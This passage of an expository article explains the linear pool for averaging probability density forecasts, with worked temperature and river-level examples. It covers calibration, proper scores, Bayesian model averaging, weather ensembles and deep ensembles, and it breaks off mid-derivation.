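# Averaging probability density forecasts from ensemble members: the linear pool and its justification

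## Density forecasts, ensembles and how they are judged

The linear pool combines several probability forecasts of one unknown quantity into a single forecast by taking a weighted average of their probability densities at each possible value of that quantity. Economists, meteorologists and risk analysts have used it for decades, usually when someone must base a single decision on several forecasts.

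Suppose two weather models forecast tomorrow's maximum temperature at an airport. Both forecasts are normal distributions (bell curves). Model A's has a mean of 18 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, and model B's has a mean of 22 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. A power company needs to buy extra electricity if the temperature passes 20 °C. The chance of that is 2% according to model A and 84% according to model B. If the company needs a single probability and has no reason to prefer either model, it might average the two and use 43%. Doing the same for every temperature is equivalent to averaging the two densities.

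### Densities, cumulative distributions and quantiles

A density forecast assigns a probability density f(y) to every value y that the unknown quantity might take. The area under the density curve between two values is the probability that the outcome will fall between them. Under model A's density, the area between 17 and 19 °C is 0.68, so the chance of a temperature in that range is 68%. The height of the curve at a point is not a probability. The cumulative distribution function F(y) is the area to the left of y, which is the probability that the outcome will be y or less. For model A, F(19) = 0.84. A quantile is the value y at which F(y) equals a given probability, so model A's 84% quantile is 19 °C. Its 50% quantile, the median, is 18 °C.

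Any of these forms can be worked out from the others. A point forecast, a single number such as "18 °C", gives much less information because it doesn't include the uncertainty.

The Bank of England's "fan chart" for inflation and economic growth, published every quarter since 1996, is a prominent density forecast. Its shaded bands widen into the future, and the darkest band holds 30% of the probability. Aastveit, Mitchell and colleagues (2018) use it as their leading example in *The Evolution of Forecast Density Combinations in Economics*.

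### Ensembles and their members

An ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same quantity, and its members are the models, model runs or experts that supply them. Usage varies a little. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020) applies "ensemble" to the combined forecast, and *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) notes that different fields use "combination forecast" and "ensemble forecast" for the same thing.

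Weather services build ensembles by running one model many times from slightly different starting conditions, all compatible with the observations. They vary the starting conditions because nobody knows the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and small errors in the estimate grow during the forecast. Machine-learning practitioners similarly train the same neural network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The resulting networks make somewhat different predictions.

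Two such networks differ only by chance, so swapping their labels changes nothing of substance, and statisticians call them exchangeable. The members of expert panels and collections of economic models are rarely exchangeable, because they differ in their data, methods and track records. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give the example of climate experts who must merge conflicting opinions into one view for a report to a government.

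Not every member issues a density. A single weather run ends in one number for tomorrow's maximum, and a neural network's output may be either one number or the mean and variance of a density, depending on its design. There are two common ways to get a distribution out of point forecasts. Forecasters can count: if 12 of 50 runs come out above 20 °C, they put the chance of exceeding 20 °C at 24%. Or they can place a bell curve around each run's number, with a width that they estimate from past errors, and average the curves. (Counting is a special case of averaging too. A bare point forecast corresponds to a cumulative distribution that jumps from 0 to 1 at the predicted number, and the average of 50 such jumps is the fraction of runs at or below each temperature.)

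Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, agree that the best course in theory would be to go back to the members' data and build one forecast from all of it. This is often impossible in practice because the data may be too extensive or confidential, and experts often cannot identify what their intuitions are based on. The alternative is to combine the forecasts themselves.

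### The linear pool

Let n members have densities f₁, …, fₙ, and give member i a weight wᵢ. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. The linear pool is

f(y) = w₁f₁(y) + w₂f₂(y) + … + wₙfₙ(y).

The conditions on the weights ensure that f is a density, because it is never negative and the total area under it is w₁ + … + wₙ = 1. When wᵢ = 1/n for every member, the pool is the simple average of the members' densities.

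Averaging the cumulative distribution functions with the same weights gives the same forecast. The cumulative distribution of the pool at y is the integral of f from −∞ to y. The integral of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the integrals, so

F(y) = w₁F₁(y) + w₂F₂(y) + … + wₙFₙ(y).

Differentiating this line gives the formula for the densities again. Averaging the members' quantiles gives a different distribution, generally a narrower one. In the temperature example, the two medians are 18 and 22 °C and their average is 20 °C, but the median of the pool is 19.3 °C.

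The pool describes an outcome that follows either model A's density or model B's, with the weights as the probabilities of the two cases. The formula then follows from the law of total probability. In this example, the pool has two humps, one near 18 °C and one near 22 °C, with a dip between them. This differs from the distribution of an average temperature. If we drew one temperature independently from each model and took their mean, the distribution of that mean would have a single hump around 20 °C.

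Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, credit the linear pool to the statistician M. Stone, as do Gneiting and Ranjan. In 1961 Stone considered a group that must make a joint decision and agrees on how good each result would be, but not on the probabilities. Stone proposed choosing weights, averaging the members' densities with them, and taking the decision with the highest expected utility under the averaged density. Equal weights make the rule democratic, since each member's opinion counts the same. Winkler (1968), in *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, considered the related problem of a decision maker with little knowledge who consults several experts and needs a single distribution for a Bayesian analysis.

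Economic surveys adopted the linear pool early. The *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, the longest-running quarterly survey of forecasts for the US economy, began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. Respondents assign probabilities to a list of ranges, and the survey publishes the equal-weight average of these histograms. Aastveit and colleagues point out that this has in effect been a linear pool since 1968, and that for much of that time few people asked how the weights should be set.

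The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) still reports the mean probabilities that its panel of 32 forecasters assigned to 11 ranges of real GDP growth, and similar averages for unemployment and inflation. The forecasters' mean probability of a fall in real GDP in the fourth quarter of 2026 was 20%. For a yes-or-no event like this, the linear pool is an average of percentages. The Philadelphia Fed's *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2019) traces one popular use of these averages to the journalist David Leonhardt, who turned them into an "Anxious Index" for the *New York Times* in 2002.

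The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) received 62 responses to its survey of professional forecasters for the first quarter of 2026. The survey asks each respondent for a point forecast and, separately, for the probabilities of different ranges. The ECB then averages the probabilities range by range. The two kinds of answer need not match. For inflation two years ahead, the average point forecast was 1.96%, while the mean of the averaged distribution was 2.00%. The ECB (2026) constructs average distributions in the same way in its Survey of Monetary Analysts, which had 71 respondents in June 2026.

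### Calibration and sharpness

A density forecast is harder to check than a point forecast. If the temperature turns out to be 19 °C, a point forecast of 18 °C was off by one degree, but a single temperature can't show whether a predicted bell curve was right. Checking density forecasts requires comparing many of them with their outcomes.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the outcomes occur. The Bank of England explains its fan chart in these terms: if economic circumstances identical to today's occurred 100 times, growth should fall in the darkest band 30 times and outside the fan 10 times.

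The usual test of calibration uses the probability integral transform (PIT), F(y), which is the forecast's cumulative probability at the observed outcome y. If the outcome is 19 °C, model A's PIT is 0.84 and model B's is 0.07. When a forecast distribution F is correct and continuous, the PIT is at most u exactly when the outcome is at most the u-quantile of F, which by definition happens with probability u. The PITs of correct forecasts are therefore uniform between 0 and 1. Over many days, about a tenth fall between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on.

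A uniform variable on [0, 1] has mean 1/2, and its square has mean 1/3, so its variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, or about 0.083. Gneiting and Ranjan call a forecast overdispersed if the variance of its PIT is below 1/12 and underdispersed if the variance is above 1/12.

When forecast distributions are too wide (underconfident), the PITs vary too little, because outcomes usually land near the middle of the distributions and the PITs bunch around 1/2. If the outcome is normally distributed and a normal forecast has the right mean but twice the true standard deviation, the variance of the PIT drops to 0.032. A forecast with half the true standard deviation is overconfident, so outcomes land in its tails too often and the variance rises to 0.148.

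Wu and Griffin describe how the same faults appear in a histogram of PITs. Distributions that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, ones that are too narrow produce a U shape, and biased ones produce a slope. A PIT variance of 1/12 is necessary for calibration but does not guarantee it, so the histogram is worth drawing even when the variance is correct.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast very useful, as an example from Gneiting and Ranjan shows. Let Y be the departure of tomorrow's temperature from its seasonal norm, and let Y be normal with mean μ and variance 1, where μ changes from day to day as a standard normal variable. One forecaster knows μ each day and issues the correct normal distribution. Another knows only the long-run record and issues the same distribution every day, normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both have uniform PITs, but the informed forecaster is more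 useful because the forecasts are sharper. Sharpness is how narrow a forecast distribution is, regardless of the outcome.

But sharpness alone does not make a forecast good. The example also includes a forecaster who gets the sign of μ wrong and issues a normal distribution with mean −μ and variance 1, which is as sharp as the informed forecaster's but mostly in the wrong place. Gneiting and Ranjan, and Wu and Griffin, therefore adopt the goal from earlier work of making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

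### Proper scores

A score rates a forecast with a single number once the outcome is in, and the average over many occasions reflects calibration and sharpness together. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the density at the outcome, −ln f(y). Lower is better. (Many authors, Wu and Griffin among them, leave out the minus sign and treat the score as a reward.) For the simple average of models A and B and an outcome of 19 °C, the calculation runs:

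- model A's density at 19 °C is 0.242 and model B's is 0.065;
- the average of the two is 0.153;
- the log score is −ln 0.153 = 1.87.

The three forecasters in the previous example have expected log scores of 1.42 for the informed one, 1.77 for the one who uses the long-run record and 3.42 for the one with the wrong sign. The score penalises both lack of sharpness and lack of calibration.

A score is proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score, calculated from their own beliefs, by reporting a distribution other than the one they believe. Not every score is proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance and states a probability p, and the penalty is the absolute difference between p and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. The expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is smallest at p = 1, so this score rewards false certainty.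 If the penalty is the squared difference instead, its expected value is smallest at p = 0.7, the probability the forecaster believes.

The log score is proper as well. If a forecaster believes the density p but reports q, the expected score rises by

∫ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)] dy,

the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which is never negative and is zero only when the two densities agree. Small changes can destroy this property. A user who cares only about heat waves might want to count the log score only on days above 30 °C, but Wu and Griffin warn that simply weighting the log score makes it improper. A forecaster facing that rule would gain by shifting probability above 30 °C, since the misses on cooler days would cost nothing.

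The other score in wide use, the continuous ranked probability score or CRPS, extends the squared gap from the rain example to a whole distribution. For every threshold z, a density forecast implies a probability F(z) that the outcome will be at most z. The CRPS takes the squared gap between that probability and what happened, and adds up the gaps over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

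where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower is again better. The squared gap rewards honesty at each threshold, so the total does too. The result is in the units of the forecast, here degrees, and for a bare point forecast it equals the absolute error. That makes the CRPS convenient for ensembles in which some members issue densities and others only points, whereas the log score needs a density.

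With an outcome of 19 °C, the two models and their simple average come out as follows.

| Forecast | PIT | Log score | CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.84 | 1.42 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.07 | 2.74 | 1.99 |
| Simple average | 0.45 | 1.87 | 0.70 |

The log score penalizes extreme surprises much more heavily than the CRPS does. If the temperature had reached 24 °C, six standard deviations above model A's mean, model A's CRPS would have been 5.4 °C, roughly the distance between its mean and the outcome. Its log score would have been 18.9, because the logarithm falls without limit as the density approaches zero. One such day can dominate a season's average log score, so a ranking of forecasts by log score may depend heavily on how they handle rare events, much more than a ranking by CRPS would.

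## How the law of total probability leads to an average of densities

Let M be the member whose description of tomorrow's temperature applies. In the airport example, M is either A or B, and the power company doesn't know which. Let D be everything the company knows, including the forecasts. The simple average follows in four steps.

1. Whatever tomorrow's temperature Y turns out to be, M has exactly one value. The event "Y is at most y" therefore splits into pieces that don't overlap, one for each member, and their probabilities add up: P(Y ≤ y | D) = Σₘ P(Y ≤ y and M = m | D).
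2. By the product rule, each piece equals P(M = m | D) × P(Y ≤ y | M = m, D). Differentiating with respect to y turns the cumulative probabilities into densities, which gives the law of total probability: p(y | D) = Σₘ P(M = m | D) p(y | M = m, D).
3. Replace p(y | M = m, D) with fₘ(y), the density that member m issued. The result is a linear pool with weights wₘ = P(M = m | D).
4. Set each of the n probabilities to 1/n. The pool becomes the simple average, f(y) = (1/n) Σₘ fₘ(y).

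With equal probabilities, the chance of passing 20 °C is 43%, as before. If the company were 70% sure of model A, steps 1 to 3 would still hold and the chance would be 27%.

We can also read the formula as generating each temperature by tossing a fair coin, then drawing from A's bell curve if it lands heads and from B's if it lands tails.

### Where the assumptions come in

The law of total probability holds for any label M that has exactly one value, such as tomorrow's wind direction, so the law alone does not justify averaging forecasts. It does so only if there is an M for which the members' densities are the conditional densities in step 2, which requires four assumptions.

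- **Exactly one description applies.** If the descriptions were "a sunny day" and "a dry day", both could apply at once, and step 1 would count the overlap twice.
- **The list is complete.** Suppose there is a 10% chance that neither model's description applies. The law then has a third term, 10% times an unknown probability, and the chance of passing 20 °C could be anywhere from 39% to 49%. Adding "none of these" to the list always makes it complete, but then somebody has to supply a density for that case.
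- **Each density is correct when its description applies.** If M = A and model A's bell curve is too narrow, step 3 puts the wrong density into the sum. The correct one also has to take account of everything in D, whereas member m may have seen only part of it.
- **The probabilities are equal.** Nothing in steps 1 to 3 implies this.

How plausible these are depends on what M means. M may identify a true or best model, one of several equally likely scenarios, or a parameter value drawn from a posterior distribution.

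### One model is true, or one member is best

In Bayesian model averaging (BMA), M is the model that generated the data. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, in *Bayesian model averaging*, object to the usual practice of selecting one model and then proceeding as if it had generated the data, because this ignores the uncertainty in the selection and makes the conclusions overconfident. BMA keeps all the models and weights them by Bayes' rule:

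P(M = m | D) = P(M = m) p(D | M = m) / Σₖ P(M = k) p(D | M = k).

Here P(M = m) is the prior probability of model m. Its marginal likelihood, p(D | M = m), is the density of the observed data D under the model, averaged over the prior for any parameters.

If we consider the models equally probable and have no data yet, this formula gives them equal weights. A single observation can change these weights. When the temperature was 19 °C, model A's density was 0.242 and model B's was 0.065, so A's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.242/(0.242 + 0.065) = 0.79. After ten days with the same two densities, the odds would be about 530,000 to 1 in favor of A.

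The weights that indifference gives also depend on how the models are listed. If model A appears twice under different names and each entry gets a weight of 1/3, the chance of passing 20 °C drops from 43% to 30% without any new information about the weather. Yao (2019) warns in *Bayesian Aggregation* that BMA, like several other methods, often performs disastrously when the list contains many similar weak models.

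Even with data, the weights still depend on the analyst's choices. In an example from Yao, the observations cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean. The analyst gives that mean a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10. Increasing this prior standard deviation to 100 or 1,000 hardly affects the fitted model, since all three priors are nearly flat over the range of the data. But it divides the marginal likelihood, and therefore the model's odds relative to other models, by roughly 10 or 100.

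The assumption that the list of models is complete causes more trouble. Statisticians call a problem M-closed if the true model is on the list and M-open if it isn't and nobody can write it down. In the M-closed case BMA has a strong justification, because its density is what the forecaster believes, and reporting that belief gives the best expected score under a proper scoring rule. In the M-open case the weights are still calculated as if one model were true. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to the model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, however small its lead. Aastveit and colleagues consider this assumption perhaps the most important drawback of BMA, since in the long run the method selects one forecast instead of combining several.

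Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, gives an example in which BMA does worse than an equal vote. Three overlapping circles each serve as a hypothesis about where class "o" lies, and a point belongs to the class if it is inside at least two of them. An equal vote among the circles therefore classifies every point correctly. BMA shifts its weight toward the circle with the lowest error rate, so its accuracy gets worse with more training data. This would happen even if the error rates were 20% and 19.99%. Minka describes BMA as "soft model selection" because the weights only express the remaining uncertainty about which single hypothesis generated all of the data.

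No weather forecaster thinks that one of five computer runs is the true atmosphere. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, therefore let M be the *best* member for a given place and time. Their members issue point forecasts x₁, …, xₙ, and the combined density is

p(y | x₁, …, xₙ) = w₁g₁(y | x₁) + … + wₙgₙ(y | xₙ),

where wₖ is the probability that member k is best and gₖ is the density of the temperature given xₖ and given that member k is best. For temperature, gₖ is a normal distribution with mean aₖ + bₖxₖ, which corrects the member's habitual bias, and a standard deviation σ that all members share. The formula thus turns point forecasts into densities and averages them at the same time. Raftery and colleagues estimated the corrections, the weights and σ from the previous 25 days of data.

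One of their examples is a 48-hour forecast for Packwood, Washington, in June 2000. The five runs used the same weather model with starting conditions from different sources. Temperatures are in kelvins (290 K is about 17 °C).

| Starting conditions | Forecast | Corrected forecast | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVN | 284.5 | 285.2 | 0.38 |
| ETA | 290.6 | 291.2 | 0.27 |
| NGM | 291.7 | 292.4 | 0.03 |
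| GEM | 290.0 | 290.8 | 0.24 |
| NOGAPS | 283.9 | 285.5 | 0.08 |

Two runs were about 6 K cooler than the other three, so the pool has two peaks, with 46% of the weight on the cooler one. Equal weights would have put 40% there. The observed temperature was 292.6 K, above all five raw forecasts but inside the pool's 90% interval. To turn the density back into an ensemble, Raftery and colleagues repeatedly picked a run at random according to these weights and drew a temperature from its density. Of their 100 simulated temperatures, 87 fell inside the 90% interval.

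Replacing "true" with "best" changes the mathematics. Ordinary BMA assumes that a single model generated all the data, so evidence against the others keeps accumulating. Raftery and colleagues allow a different member to be best on each occasion. Their wₖ is roughly the share of occasions on which member k was best, and several weights can stay well above zero however long the record gets. The likelihood they maximize is a product, over occasions, of weighted sums, whereas the likelihood in ordinary BMA is a weighted sum of products. Minka's circles are therefore not an objection to this method, even though it is also called BMA.

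With this meaning of M, equal weights require every member to be best equally often, which is different from being equally accurate. The NGM run had the third-lowest average error of the five but a weight of only 0.03, because its forecasts were so similar to those of the AVN and ETA runs that they added little.

The density gₖ describes the temperature on occasions when member k is best, when its errors are smaller than usual. Using each member's ordinary error distribution instead would generally make the pool too wide. Raftery and colleagues largely avoided this by estimating σ together with the weights. In their test on temperatures in the Pacific Northwest from January to June 2000, the 90% intervals contained 90.0% of the outcomes and the 66.7% intervals contained 66.9%.

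### Equally likely scenarios

A weather service that runs one model from many slightly different starting conditions has no reason to expect any particular run to do best. M is then the scenario that the atmosphere will follow, and each run has probability 1/n. Le Coz, Tantet and colleagues (2023) likewise explain in *A barycenter-based approach for the multi-model ensembling of subseasonal forecasts* that the members of a standard ensemble have weights of 1/n because they are equally probable.

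The weights P(M = m) are equal if the runs are exchangeable, because swapping the runs' labels then can't change these probabilities. Since they sum to 1, each is 1/n. A track record can't justify unequal weights, because run 7 today has only its number in common with run 7 yesterday.

The symmetry argument often applies to only part of an ensemble. In *Joint probabilistic forecasting of wind speed and temperature using Bayesian model averaging*, Baran and Möller (2014) used an 11-member Hungarian ensemble in which ten runs started from perturbed conditions and one "control" run started from the unperturbed estimate. The ten perturbed runs should share one weight, but the control run can have a different one. They also used an eight-member ensemble from the University of Washington. Its members are not exchangeable because their starting conditions came from different sources, so the symmetry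 argument doesn't apply to it.

Even perfect exchangeability concerns only the runs' labels. Suppose 49 runs predict between 17 and 20 °C and one predicts 27 °C. A forecaster who has seen these values could reasonably give the outlying run a weight below 1/50. Keeping the weights equal after seeing the forecasts requires a stronger assumption, for example that the runs are random draws from the correct distribution of the outcome.

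Forecasters can test that assumption. If five runs and the outcome are six independent draws from one distribution, each has a 1/6 chance of being the lowest and a 1/6 chance of being the highest, so the outcome falls within the range of the runs with probability 4/6, or 66.7%. In the data of Raftery and colleagues, the range of the five runs contained only 29% of the temperatures and 54% of the sea-level pressures. They note that US, Canadian and European global ensembles have also been too narrow, and think this is almost inevitable because ensembles capture only some of the sources of uncertainty. Errors in the model's physics, for instance, may affect every run.

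The list of scenarios is also never complete if we take it literally, because the atmosphere won't follow any of 50 runs exactly. Each run has to represent a set of similar outcomes, and a bell curve around its forecast is one way to describe that set.

The common way to combine ensembles from several weather models is to put all the runs together and weight them equally. Le Coz and colleagues point out that this treats every run from every model as an independent draw from the same distribution, which is rarely true. Equal weighting also makes a model's influence depend on the size of its ensemble. If one service supplies 51 runs and another 11, weighting the runs equally gives the first service 82% of the total weight. Weighting the services equally would give each of the 51 runs a weight of 1/102 and each of the 11 runs a weight of 1/22. Exchangeability within each ensemble doesn't determine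 which weighting is right.

Economists often write scenarios by hand, such as "oil prices double" or "the central bank keeps rates high". These aren't random draws, so neither symmetry nor sampling justifies giving them equal probabilities. With equal probabilities, adding a second recession scenario would also make a recession look more likely. Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Concordance for Parameter Optimisation and Mixture Synthesis*, instead choose the scenario probabilities that bring the pool as close as possible to a reference distribution from a statistical model, so the weights are only as good as that reference distribution. They measure closeness by how often an optimal classifier would mistake a draw from one distribution for a draw from the other.

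### Draws from a posterior distribution

A single model with unknown parameters offers infinitely many descriptions of the outcome, one for each parameter value θ. The sum in the law of total probability becomes an integral:

p(y | D) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

The density p(θ | D) is the posterior distribution, which expresses how plausible each parameter value is given the data. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) point out in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that this equation, which uses only the sum and product rules of probability, is uncontroversial. For a neural network, however, the parameters are the network's weights, often millions of them, and nobody can compute the integral exactly.

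The standard approach is a Monte Carlo estimate, which replaces the integral with an average over random draws. Draw θ₁, …, θₙ from the posterior and calculate

f(y) = (1/n) Σᵢ p(y | θᵢ).

This is the simple average again, but the weights of 1/n now come from the sampling and are no longer the probability that each member is right. The average doesn't require any of the n draws to be the true parameter value, or the list of draws to be complete, since it is only a sample from a much longer list. Plausible parameter values turn up more often in the draws, so the members already reflect the evidence in the data. Weighting them by their posterior density as well would count that evidence twice.

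At a fixed y, the values p(y | θᵢ) are independent draws with mean p(y | D) and some standard deviation s(y). The variance of their sum is n·s(y)². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance s(y)²/n and a standard error of s(y)/√n. Halving this sampling error requires four times as many members.

Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is normal with an unknown mean θ and a standard deviation of 1 °C, and that the posterior for θ is normal with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 1 °C. The correct chance of exceeding 20 °C is 50%. A single draw of θ gives a probability that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, for the same reason that the PITs of a correct forecast are uniform, so its standard deviation is √(1/12) = 0.29. The standard error of the average is 13 percentage points with 5 members, 4 points with 50 and 1.3 points with 500.

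The 1/√n rule requires independent draws. If every pair of draws gives values with a correlation of 0.2, an average over 50 members is less precise than an average over five independent ones. The draws also have to come from the posterior. If they come from some other distribution q(θ), the average converges to ∫ p(y | θ) q(θ) dθ, which is the wrong integral, and adding members does not correct the error. In principle, weights proportional to p(θᵢ | D)/q(θᵢ) correct it, but the weights are then no longer equal. If the model itself is wrong, the integral over the posterior is also wrong, even with perfect sampling.

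### Networks trained from different seeds

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several neural networks, five by default, from different seeds. Machine-learning researchers call such a set of networks a deep ensemble. For numerical predictions, the paper uses the simple average of the networks' normal densities as the forecast. Researchers disagree about whether the networks count as posterior draws.

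Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented the method as a non-Bayesian alternative. Like Minka, they regard Bayesian model averaging as a soft way of selecting one model, whereas an ensemble combines models into a more powerful one, which should help when none of the individual models is true.

Wilson and Izmailov disagree because combining models in that sense enlarges the set of hypotheses, as a vote among Minka's circles does, whereas a deep ensemble retrains one architecture on one dataset. As the data increase and the posterior concentrates on a single hypothesis, the networks should converge on that hypothesis, as a Bayesian average would. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) likewise treats the trained networks as approximate posterior samples, because training runs from different random starting points reach different solutions that fit the data well.

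Training looks for a maximum of the posterior (or of the likelihood), but a random draw from the posterior rarely lands exactly on one. *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022) therefore describes the members as modes (local peaks) of the posterior rather than samples from it. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021), which defends the Bayesian interpretation, gives much the same description, in which the method replaces the posterior with an average of point masses at local maxima.

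*Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* mentions linear models as an exception, which a model with two weights can illustrate. Suppose the weights have independent standard normal priors and the data determine that they sum to exactly 3. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step until the sum is right, so their difference stays at its random starting value. If the starting weights come from the prior, that difference has exactly its posterior distribution, and each trained model is a posterior draw. But if the data measure the sum with some noise, the posterior includes a range of sums around 3, while every run that simply fits the data still ends at exactly 3. In this example, training from different seeds captures the uncertainty about the difference, which the data don't measure, but not the uncertainty about the sum, which they measure imperfectly.

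Equal weights are also hard to justify if the members are peaks of the posterior. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) points out that several runs may converge to the same peak and that different peaks may have very different posterior probabilities. The fraction of runs that end at a peak depends on how many starting points lead there, and it need not match the peak's posterior probability.

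Wilson and Izmailov argue that an accurate forecast requires only a good approximation to the integral, not posterior samples. Once one parameter setting is in the average, another that makes nearly the same predictions adds little, even if both are highly plausible. Networks at different peaks of the posterior tend to make different predictions, so a few of them may approximate the integral better than many draws around one peak.

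Wilson and Izmailov tested this on a small regression problem, using 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, to get a nearly exact answer. The forecast from a deep ensemble moved quickly toward that answer as they added networks, up to 50. A standard Bayesian approximation built around a single peak was far too confident in the gaps between the data, and drawing more samples from it hardly helped. This is good evidence that deep ensembles can beat one common approximation on a small problem. In another experiment, with blurred and otherwise corrupted images, they improved on plain deep ensembles by also sampling around each solution, which suggests that using the peaks alone leaves out some of the uncertainty.

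The case for a simple average of such networks doesn't depend on this dispute. Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, use equal weights because their networks differ only in the random initialization, so they expect no systematic differences between them. This is the symmetry argument again, and it doesn't require a posterior. Networks trained from different seeds are also independent draws from the distribution of networks that the training procedure can produce, so their average forecast converges at the 1/√n rate to the average over all possible seeds. That limit may or may not be close to the Bayesian integral.

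## Averaging densities compared with averaging point forecasts

Most research on combining forecasts concerns point forecasts, and people averaged numbers long before they averaged densities. Wang and colleagues trace the idea to the statistician Francis Galton, who visited an ox-weighing competition in 1906 and found that the average of 787 guesses was very close to the ox's weight. Averaging numbers is simpler than averaging densities, and for some purposes it gives the same result.

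Suppose two models forecast tomorrow's peak river level in a town. The low model's forecast is N(7, 1), a normal distribution with mean 7 m and variance 1 m². The high model's forecast is N(10, 1). The town has no reason to prefer either model, so it gives each a weight of 1/2. The average of the two point forecasts is 8.5 m.

### Means, medians and modes

The mean of a density f is ∫ y f(y) dy. For the linear pool, this is

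∫ y Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ(y) dy = Σᵢ wᵢ ∫ y fᵢ(y) dy = Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ,

where mᵢ is the mean of member i's density. The pool's mean is therefore the average of the members' means, which is also 8.5 m here.

If Y has mean m and variance v, a point forecast a has an expected squared error of v + (m − a)², so the mean is the best single number to report under squared error. A user who needs one number and cares about squared error can thus average the point forecasts and ignore the densities, provided that each member's point forecast is the mean of its density.

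Under absolute error, the best point forecast is the median, and the average of the members' medians is generally not the pool's median. The two agree in the river example only because the pool is symmetric around 8.5 m. If the town gave the low model a weight of 70%, the weighted average of the medians would be 7.9 m, but the pool's median would be 7.56 m. Half the probability lies below the median, and the low model holds 70% of it, so the median stays inside that model's hump. With the same weights, moving the high model's forecast from 10 m to 20 m would raise the average of the medians by 3 m but the pool's median by only about 1 cm.

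With equal weights, the pool has two modes, or most likely values, at 7.04 m and 9.96 m, each with a density of 0.202. The averaged point forecast, 8.5 m, has a density of only 0.130 and is the least likely level between the two modes.

Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, show that an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if the means are more than two standard deviations apart. A normal curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its mean and upward beyond that. If the midpoint between the means is more than one standard deviation from each, both curves bend upward there, and their average has a dip. The river models' means are three standard deviations apart, so their pool has two peaks. If the high model had predicted 8.8 m, the pool would have had a single broad peak.

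### The variance of the pool

Let vᵢ be the variance of member i's density. Under that density the mean of Y² is vᵢ + mᵢ², so under the pool it is Σᵢ wᵢ(vᵢ + mᵢ²). Subtracting the square of the pool's mean m̄ gives the pool's variance:

v = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ + Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ² − m̄² = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ + Σᵢ wᵢ(mᵢ − m̄)².

The pool's variance is thus the members' average variance plus their disagreement, which is the variance of their means around m̄. Knüppel and Krüger (2019), in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, credit this decomposition to Wallis (2005). In the river example, the average member variance is 1 and the disagreement is (1.5² + 1.5²)/2 = 2.25, so the pool's variance is 3.25 and its standard deviation is 1.8 m.

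Averaging the point forecasts discards both terms. The result would still be 8.5 m if both models had predicted 8.5 m, or if one had predicted 1 m and the other 16 m, and it would still be 8.5 m if each model's standard deviation had been 5 m. Putting the members' typical bell curve around the average, which gives N(8.5, 1), restores the average member variance but leaves out the disagreement. (Whether outcomes really vary as much as the pool's variance implies is a separate question, and Knüppel and Krüger show that they often don't.)

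### A decision that depends on the chance of a flood

Suppose the town floods if the river rises above 10 m. A temporary barrier costs $100,000 and would prevent $1 million of damage, so it is worth putting up if the chance of a flood is above 10%.

| Forecast | Mean (m) | Variance (m²) | Chance of passing 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low model | 7 | 1 | 0.1% |
| High model | 10 | 1 | 50% |
| Linear pool | 8.5 | 3.25 | 25% |
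| N(8.5, 1) | 8.5 | 1 | 7% |
| N(8.5, 3.25) | 8.5 | 3.25 | 20% |

The averaged point forecast is 1.5 m below the flood level, but it doesn't give the probability of a flood. N(8.5, 1) puts that probability at 7%, so the town would leave the barrier in storage. Under the pool, leaving it there has an expected cost of $250,000, compared with $100,000 for putting it up.

The forecast in the last row of the table has the same mean and variance as the pool but a different shape. Its chance of passing 10 m is close to the pool's and would lead to the same decision. But its chance of passing 13 m is 0.6%, about nine times the pool's 0.07%. A user with a more extreme threshold would therefore need the pool itself.

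Power traders face similar decisions, and Nitka and Weron (2023) note in *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices* that trading on density forecasts can earn significantly higher profits than trading on point forecasts alone.

For other decisions, the averaged point forecast is enough. If pumping costs the town $20,000 per meter of river level, its expected cost is 8.5 × $20,000 = $170,000, whatever the shape of the distribution.

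### Disagreement and the error of the averaged point

There is a simple formula for how much averaging helps a point forecast. Let the members' point forecasts be x₁, …, xₙ, with average x̄, and let the outcome be y. Each member's error is

xᵢ − y = (x̄ − y) + (xᵢ − x̄).

Squaring this and averaging over the members gives

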